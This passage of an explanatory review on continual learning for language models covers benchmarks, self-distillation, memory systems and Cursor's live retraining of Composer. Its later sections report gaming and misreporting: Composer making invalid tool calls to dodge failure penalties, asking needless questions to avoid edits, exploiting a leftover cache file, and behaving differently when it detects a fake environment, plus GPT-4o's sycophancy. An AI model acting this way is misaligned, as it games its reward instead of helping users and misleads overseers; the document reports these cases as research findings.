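The third setting uses the annual reports that American public companies file with their regulator. The model read the full text of a report, usually 10,000 to 13,000 tokens, and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on about 500 reports per year, in order from 2015 to 2020, and tested it on both past and future years. The base model was right about half the time, the same as random guessing.

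The model got worse with GRPO on both past and future years. GRPO's reward depends on what the share price did, so a sensible prediction loses points if the price moves for an unrelated reason, and training then reinforces lucky attempts. GEPA added general advice about reading company reports, and its revised prompts lowered the following year's profits in a simulated trading test. ACE improved results on past years but not future ones. SFT stayed near chance, and In-place TTT averaged 46.9%.

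Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% throughout. SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years but rose to about 62% on future ones, which the researchers take as a sign of a weak but lasting signal that had accumulated. The evidence for this is thin. At the last stage that still had a future year to predict, only the 50 test reports from 2020 were left, so 62% means 31 correct predictions. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and the study tried eight methods, which makes it more likely that one of them would do so by chance. A model that had only learned to answer "up" more often would also improve in a year when most of the shares rose.

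### Agents that change their own environment

In the last setting, the changes come from the model's own actions. An agent working in a copy of Gmail might have to create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. If it gets the first step wrong, the later ones may be impossible. A program checks the state of the app after each step, and the chain counts as a success only if every step is correct.

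The researchers tested only two methods here, on models of different sizes. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After SFT on successful runs by larger models, it completed 60.0% of one-step chains, 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

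Both methods helped at every length, but these results can't show which is better. They also don't show an agent learning within a chain, because the 8B model had learned beforehand from stronger agents. ACE built its playbook from 25 to 30 chains with no separate test set, so some of its gain may come from having tried the same chains before.

### The original self-distillation method

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of SDFT in which the teacher's prompt includes an expert's answer to the question. The student learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation, as in the twenty-facts study. Adding such demonstrations to the prompt raised the share of examples in a tool-use dataset that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved from 42% to 100%. SDFT is meant to move this temporary improvement into the weights.

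The researchers trained the model on three tasks separately and measured its old abilities by its average score on six unrelated benchmarks. That average was 65.5% before training.

| Training task | Method | New task | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | SFT | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Science questions | SDFT | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | SFT | 63.2% | 56.0% |
| Tool use | SDFT | 70.6% | 65.4% |
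| Medical questions | SFT | 35.5% | 60.2% |
| Medical questions | SDFT | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more and forgot less on all three, at about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time.

The Berkeley version replaces this teacher with the model saved at the end of the previous stage, and the paper mentions demonstrations only when it describes the original version. If the Berkeley teacher was given none, it had no information about a changed fact and could only pull the student back towards the old answer. That would explain why the model trained with this version of SDFT kept its earlier skills but learned almost no new facts. The original teacher also changes as the student trains, because its weights are a moving average of the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher gave worse results, while using the current student as its own teacher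 made training unstable.

The original method, SDFT, can teach facts. A model trained with it on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after the model's pre-training, got every detail right in 89% of answers, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%. However, the model had no outdated answers to unlearn, and it trained on questions about many facts together. When O'Neill and colleagues taught invented facts one at a time, distillation lost most of them.

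### The limits of testing one 8B model

SDFT depends on a model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt, which tends to improve with size. On the science questions, it did worse than SFT in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. A ranking of methods on Qwen3-8B might therefore be quite different on a larger model, or on the same model with reasoning mode on.

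Tests on one model can still show that a method doesn't suit every kind of change. GRPO handled changed facts comparatively well and financial filings badly, starting from the same weights both times. The Berkeley researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking.

They also conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of their settings. But none of the eight methods looks up the current article when a question arrives, an obvious way to handle a changed fact. In the test on natural disasters, a model that received the correct article with each question got every detail right 91% of the time, slightly more often than SDFT.

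### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

GRPO and the original SDFT both train a model on its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this keeps a model close to its starting point, and that the distance from the starting point determines how much it forgets. They measure the distance on questions x from the new task as

average over x of KL(π₀ ‖ π), where KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

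The sum runs over possible answers y. The original model gives each answer the probability π₀(y|x), and the fine-tuned model gives it π(y|x).

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Reinforcement learning samples A six times as often as B, so it tends to strengthen them in that proportion. When C has fallen to 0.01, A is about 0.85 and B is 0.14, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.78. SFT on examples that all happen to give B might lead to probabilities of 0.01 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.01 for C. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the SFT model's divergence from the original is 3.25.

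The researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any digit of the right parity, so that "2" was a correct answer for a picture of an 8, and then measured how much it had forgotten about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, even with each change weighted by its Fisher importance, as in EWC. That may be one reason penalties on weight changes protect old skills unevenly.

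In this experiment, the researchers also calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. A model trained on those labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning seems to protect against forgetting only through its tendency to find solutions close to the original model.

They also fine-tuned dozens of 3-billion-parameter language models on mathematics, science and tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning kept more of the old abilities than SFT, and KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy and two were off-policy, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The on-policy methods forgot less, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

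Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They also found an approximation that takes less compute. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but answers written once by the original model were not enough.

A later experiment found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting, though less than SFT. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn. Its average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after learning each task to 48.5% at the end with GRPO, and from 62.8% to 40.3% with SFT. They argue that KL divergence should be measured on the old tasks, because a model can stay close to its original answers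 on a new task while changing a great deal on an old one.

On-policy data can also fail to protect a model when the training signal is poor. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the SDPO of Hübotter and colleagues on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. With a frozen teacher, the model's mathematics score rose to 56.4% and then fell to 34.4% by the end, while its tool-use score, which started at 48.9%, dropped to 9.9%. GRPO finished above the base model in every category. SDPO's teacher corrects every token, so training can reinforce the teacher's mistakes and formatting habits along with its useful corrections.

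*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) most directly challenges the idea that on-policy data is the main reason some models forget less, at least in distillation. The researchers distilled larger models into smaller ones and varied the source of the answers separately from the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers mattered much less. Larger steps usually move a model's probabilities further, so these results fit the claim that forgetting follows KL divergence.

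The Berkeley comparison also used different learning rates. On the unrelated tasks and the financial filings, SFT was trained at a tenth of SDFT's rate because it had collapsed at the higher rate. A lower rate should have helped SFT retain old skills, so it can't explain why SDFT retained more. But it may well explain why SFT stayed near chance on the filings, where it made only about 16 small updates for each year of reports.

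## Learning from notes and long context, without changing weights

Most of the methods in the Berkeley comparison change a model's weights. An agent (a model that software runs in a loop so it can act and see the results) can also improve with fixed weights if its prompt includes something from its earlier work. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carry experience forward this way. This keeps new lessons from overwriting old ones in the weights, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the conflict between plasticity and stability only moves from the weights to the prompt. Old and new records compete for space there, and the wrong ones can be included.

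### What each kind of memory loses

Suppose an agent is answering questions about an unfamiliar shop database. After several failed queries, it finds that electronics prices are in cents and all other prices are in dollars. The simplest way to keep this lesson is to leave the whole history in the context window. That loses nothing until the window is full, but the lesson may be one line among thousands of irrelevant ones.

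Compaction replaces the history with a summary. The summary may keep the rule about cents but drop the query that revealed it, or keep a decision but drop the reason. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, complains that Claude Code would often reverse an optimisation he and it had worked out together, because the summary had left out the explanation.

With a notes file, the model writes down what seems useful and reads it back later, so it loses anything that didn't seem useful at the time. A note can also be worse than no note. Suppose an agent writes "total refunds: $4,310" without listing the individual refunds. If one of them later turns out to be wrong, the total is wrong too, and the agent can't recompute it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that models in this position confidently give a wrong value unless they decline to answer. A more capable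 model can't repair the note either, because the information it needs is gone.

A retrieval system stores many short memories outside the prompt and inserts the ones that look relevant to the current task. The rule about cents is no help if the system fails to retrieve it for a question about "spending". The system can also retrieve a memory that misleads the model. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) took 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, gave the agent memories from five systems, and traced 115 failures to those memories. Agents applied an old fix to the wrong component or kept following it after evidence contradicted it.

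In an edited playbook such as ACE's, the lesson might become "check the units of every price column". Repeated revision can degrade such general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested ACE and similar methods and found that lessons revised step by step scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons drawn from all the experience at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the raw record and rebuilding the lessons from it, but provides no comparison showing that this works better.

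### Six tasks with a hidden structure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests all five kinds of memory on the same problems. The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of problems that share a structure the agent has to discover.

| Task | Sequence | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the code and tests are |
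| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which channels exist, even when silent |
| Epidemiology | 20 reports on an invented disease | Which traits predict survival |
| Database | 40 questions about product reviews | Table names, units and formats |
| Poker | 120 hands against fixed opponents | Each opponent's habits |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture shop | Growth rates by product and city |

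The example about cents and dollars comes from the database task. Its database contains real Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, but the researchers gave the columns cryptic names, such as "vrf" for verified purchases. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used)/15, and a wrong one scores zero. An agent that remembers the right table and column can answer with one query and score 0.93, while an agent starting from scratch might need three and score 0.8.

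After question 20, the researchers change the database. They rename one table and remove some of its rows, so an old query on it fails and the agent can tell that something is wrong. The change to electronics prices is harder to detect. A new column holds the updated prices, but the old column is still there, so an agent that relies on its memory can query the old column and get a plausible but outdated number with no error message.

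A strong model could score well on these tasks without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem, and computed

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system's gain is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves with experience. If the maximum score is 1 and a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.6 with it, its gain is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A stronger system that went from 0.85 to 0.90 would have the same gain, although its score rose by only 0.05. On the database task, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.205 per question without experience and 0.551 with it, a gain of about 44%.

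### Full history compared with memory systems

The table shows the average gain over the six tasks for the three models the researchers tested with more than one kind of memory. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes | 18.2% | $31.5 |
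| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (retrieval) | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (playbook) | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest gain of all twelve systems. ACE cost more than three times as much as full history on the same model and gained less than half as much. The cheapest system, Gemini 3 Flash with full history, gained 16.4% for $7.6. But Mem0 tied with full history on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code came within 1.5 points of full history on Sonnet 4.6. The stated margins of error are several points wide, and they exclude error in the scores without experience, which the researchers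 measured only once for each system and task.

The leaderboard has since changed slightly. On 25 November 2026, the *Continual Learning Bench* page run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, showed Sonnet 4.6 at 24.1% both with full history and in Claude Code. Mem0 scored 22.4%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with full history at 18.9%. The page still listed the same twelve systems, none of which used a model released in the second half of 2026.

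The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In radio monitoring, a transmitter may go silent for many scans, and the agent has to keep reporting its channel. GPT-5.4 scored 0.51 per scan with its full history and 0.22 without any. With ACE's playbook it also scored 0.22, perhaps because the task calls for a list of exact frequencies and the playbook holds advice. On the software task, though, ACE scored highest of any system.

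Notes hurt performance most at poker. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over the 120 hands when it started afresh on each hand. It won 340 with its full history, a difference that could be chance, but only 115 with its own notes. On the sales task, notes worked as well as full history. A growth rate fits in a line of notes, but a judgment about an opponent based on a few hands is easy to get wrong and, once written down, affects every later hand.

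The test is also short, which favours full history. Its longest sequence has 120 problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in a year at one company. *SCLATE* (2026) ran agents through 30 simulated workdays, and every kind of memory beat having none on all ten models tested. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, most of them with Hermes, an agent whose own notes and stored skills were already good.

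### How agents misread their experience

Asawa and colleagues describe two cases in which agents went wrong despite having the right information. On the sales task, an agent whose forecast scored 0.945 decided that it had overestimated New York sales of a king-size bed frame, and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its next forecast scored 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated sales of the same bed frame, and predicted growth of 16% a year, reaching 580. The agent let the latest score override what it had seen over several years, even though each score covered 75 predictions and a change of 0.009 is almost no evidence about one product.

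On its fifteenth report in the epidemiology task, an agent lacked the variables it needed for 28 of the 36 patient groups, although earlier reports had contained them. The agent concluded that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same three survival figures for all 28. It scored 0.005, while the highest score it could expect on an average report was 0.162.

The researchers also split each system's gain by when it arose. They call the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions "stability", because the agent can draw only on experience from before the change, and they call the rest "plasticity". Full history on GPT-5.4 had almost no stability gain, so nearly all its improvement came on problems similar to the ones just before them. Sonnet 4.6 with notes had the largest stability gain. So although full history led on average, it was not the best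 at carrying lessons across a change.

Whether a benchmark can detect such differences depends on how its tasks relate to each other. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) covered coding, research and language reasoning, and compared sequences built so that later tasks reuse earlier partial solutions, evidence or workflows with ordinary sequences, which don't guarantee such reuse. The ordinary sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, while those built for reuse showed clear differences in plasticity. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from the agent's experience, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse. A memory design that does well on tasks built for reuse can therefore still do harm in a job where successive tasks have little in common.

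### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests learning by having models play one game repeatedly. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The playthrough has 21 objectives, which the player has to discover.

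According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model now plays the game ten times and is scored on the better of its last two playthroughs. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map and a folder for notes. For most models, the software compacts the history whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough, so a model can be sure of keeping a specific lesson only by writing it in its notes.

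Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year before, but they did so from their first playthrough, so their lead came from skill they already had.

The models had most of their trouble with a rule called fatigue. Damage in this game moves cards out of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds, because they chased objectives without first dealing with nearby threats. They also tried few of the possible decks, although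 the strongest deck may let a player score twice as much as the weakest.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's written advice, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models were better at following a procedure than at applying general advice.

For its first comparison with people, Epoch AI relied on one expert's recollection of a near-perfect game. Between 15 July and 15 August, it recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out early. They played a text version through the same game engine. They could play up to ten times and were paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. The best human score so far is all 21 objectives.

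### Separating a high score from learning

Epoch AI now measures learning by running each model a second time with only two playthroughs and telling it that both count.

learning score = best of the last two of ten playthroughs − best of two playthroughs without practice

The learning score is a model's score after practice minus its score without practice. A model that scores 15 with practice and 14 without it has learned little, while one that scores 9 with practice and 4 without it has a learning score of 5. Both scores are the better of two playthroughs, so the longer run doesn't score higher merely because it includes more attempts. In July 2026, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and that other frontier models gained two to three.

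That is real improvement in three months, but the samples are small (five runs per model, down from ten), and the five-objective figure comes from a single setting. The improvement is also hard to compare with human learning. A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compares each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. People knew the early playthroughs didn't count, which may exaggerate how much they learned.

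OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the strongest total score, far above earlier models, by exploiting one card that let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel. The best human participant had used the same trick. Epoch AI considered it legitimate but banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure all-round learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Astra's published score comes from a run without the card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and Epoch AI found that banning it made no significant difference to several of them. Finding the trick through practice would be a kind of learning, but a total score can't show whether Astra found it that way or worked it out from the card's text before its first move.

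Performance can also depend on when the software shortens the history, a step called compaction. In August, Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the limit of each model's context window. At the 250,000-token setting, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, equal to 2.5 of the 21 objectives, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. Because keeping more of the raw history helped only one of the two models, the advantage of full history on Continual Learning Bench may not hold for every model or for much longer tasks.

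Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the original version of the benchmark in July. It praised the game but criticised the test of learning, saying the set-up "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning it failed to bring out what the models could do. Agents left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors proposed turning off notes or compaction to see what each contributed. Epoch AI judged the game impractical for models without any notes or compaction, so it responded with the learning score, which reduces the use of notes without removing it.

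Epoch AI turned down most of the other proposals. It would not force agents to reorganise their notes or warn them before compaction, because it regards managing notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure. It tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost much more and added little. It found the case for one standard compaction method compelling but kept each company's own, since customers would use those. Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn. The models were tested with ordinary software around them, and a better notes system might raise their scores.

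*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 realistic simulated jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments, but this figure doesn't separate what the agent learned during the job from what it could already do. Allowing a second attempt after feedback raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though retrying the same assignment tests correction more than lasting learning.

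### The dispute over learning on the job

These results bear on whether AI systems need a new way to learn. Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a main reason large companies weren't using language models to transform their work. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast. The models never improved with feedback the way his human editors had, and they lost whatever they picked up in a session when it ended.

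Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every failure, the teacher improves the written instructions for the next student, but no instructions will let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, for any white-collar work.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI replied in the newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert argued that hardly anyone had given a model the full context of their job. For example, all the posts on Interconnects would come to about 500,000 tokens and fit into an existing context window, but Lambert had never tried giving them to a model. Lambert expected better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027, and saw no reason why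 models should learn the way people do. *When Memories Get Good* makes a similar case for long context, good summaries and detailed documentation, and describes its training proposal as an untested sketch.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills on the job. One answer is that training a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace, such as recognising a type of cell on slides prepared using one laboratory's method.

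The board game results partly support Lambert, because models with fixed weights improved without a new learning algorithm. They went from no measurable learning in July to gains of two to five objectives in October, and Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes. The size of the gains supports Patel more. The best system on Continual Learning Bench captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it, and a model that could play poker profitably lost most of its winnings when it relied on its own notes.

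Neither benchmark tests Patel's central claim, because both use tasks whose lessons can be put into words, unlike playing the saxophone. The published results include no system that updates its weights, so they can't show whether that would work better. The twenty-facts experiment showed that weight updates lose lessons too. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel again argued that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if all it can carry from one session to the next is text files.

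Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, telling Transformer that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". "Satisfying" is open to interpretation, but the public results up to early December fall well short of a solution. Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives out of 21 after eight practice playthroughs, which is a good result but far from what Patel wants from an employee. Patel expected less from 2026. He thought a company would probably release something that year that it called continual learning, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

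## Composer and GPT-4o: retraining on users' reactions

On Continual Learning Bench and in Epoch AI's board game, agents learned through notes and history while their weights stayed fixed. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, instead updates the weights of its coding agent, Composer, by retraining it on users' reactions. It has released a new version as often as every five hours. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

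### A new Composer every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes Cursor's method. Reinforcement learning for coding models usually happens in simulation, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and a program or another model scores the result. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason to train on real sessions in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and it then behaves differently than it does with users.

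One cycle of the live method has five steps.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond to the model's work, over billions of tokens.
3. Cursor turns these responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
5. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. If it shows no significant drop, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

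Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, so sending out a full copy several times a day would be slow. In simulated training, Cursor sends only the differences between one version and the next, which compress to a few gigabytes, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology.

Cursor keeps Composer's exact reward secret. It has published a simplified version of the reward for an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a suggestion 0.75 points if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. Showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

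0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of things like the length of the suggestion. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users took 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still take about 30. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

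### Why the reactions have to be recent

Tab and Composer both use a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights from the model's own behaviour:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the response's log-probability)

This holds only if the data is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the logged responses come from a slightly outdated model, and Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh ones. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

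Suppose users prefer somewhat shorter replies than Composer gives them, and an update on their reactions shortens the replies. If Cursor continued training on the same log, the replies would keep getting shorter, because the log contains no reactions to replies that are too short. With a new log every five hours, the next update can include users' complaints about terse replies. On-policy training also tends to cause less forgetting, as the experiments on SDFT and GRPO suggested.

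Live data is noisy even when it is fresh. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A user normally gives a task once and sees one result, so a bad reaction may mean that the model did badly or that the task was impossible. Because of this noise, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues need large batches to make progress. Cassano calls the process "pretty inefficient", because expensive chips stand idle while Cursor waits for reactions. Training on live data also can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and it would get no feedback.

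The five-hour cycle suits short tasks, where the user usually responds within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. The user's judgment of finished work is a clearer signal than a reaction to one edit, but it would arrive later and less often. Cassano expects Cursor will eventually have to lengthen the cycle again.

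### Gains in an A/B test

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Cursor reported these changes for Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without giving the number of users, the starting rates or a margin of error. It also didn't specify whether the percentages are relative. If users had expressed dissatisfaction in 10% of follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%.

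The first two measures are also close to what the training probably rewards, since Cursor bases part of the reward on edits and looks for signs that users are pleased or annoyed. An improvement in these measures shows that the training increases what it rewards, but it is weaker evidence that the code got better, because a user can keep an edit without reading it, and a bug that appears a month later comes too late to affect the reward.

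Live training seems to have contributed a modest share of Composer's progress. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and Cursor attributes the gain to further pre-training on code and reinforcement learning in simulation. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs part of Composer's infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top".

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

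Jackson, Trapani and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer got better scores through behaviour that didn't help users.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

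Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A normal attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing. Training discarded broken calls, so it never rewarded them directly. But every failed attempt made normal attempts at such tasks less likely, and the lost probability had to go to other outputs. Broken calls were the only kind of failure that training never made less likely, which is probably why they spread. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples, so in this example a broken call would score −1, which is worse than the average for a normal attempt.

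In the second case, Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, even when the request was clear enough. This was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and it tests its models for over-eager editing. However, part of the reward came from the edits, and Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Under the same scoring, an edit with a 40% chance of being right scores −0.2 on average, while a question scores zero.

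Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still needs the bug fixed. A sound reward would at some point score another question below an attempt, but Cursor says a quirk in its reward function kept this from ever happening. If the reward had not been changed, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate. It has not explained the quirk or published the new formula.

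Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that hacks are a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get something done and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Their second example only partly supports this, since they credit the company's monitoring rather than user complaints. The argument also depends on the reward reflecting what users want. Mistakes in live training, such as a broken tool call, also waste customers' time, while failed attempts in simulation waste only computing time.

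### The loop after Composer 2

Cassano said in the interview, a few weeks after Composer 2 launched, that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours and trying to shorten the interval. This is the latest confirmation that the loop was running.

Cursor's later announcements focus on other methods. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a short hint at the point where the model made a mistake. Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, many of them made by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. Training on synthetic tasks also led to reward hacks. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out how a deleted function had been defined.

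Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a larger model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and agents. This model also learns from users, but in one long training run before release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes an even longer reinforcement learning run on tasks that take many hours. None of the three announcements mentions live updates, so it is unclear whether Cursor still retrains Composer every few hours. Cursor kept Composer 2.5 on sale alongside Grok 4.5 and promised more models of that size.

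### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o much less often, releasing five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones and evaluated the result.

The update of 25 April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two postmortems, explains that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter people or agree with them to win their approval.

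An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

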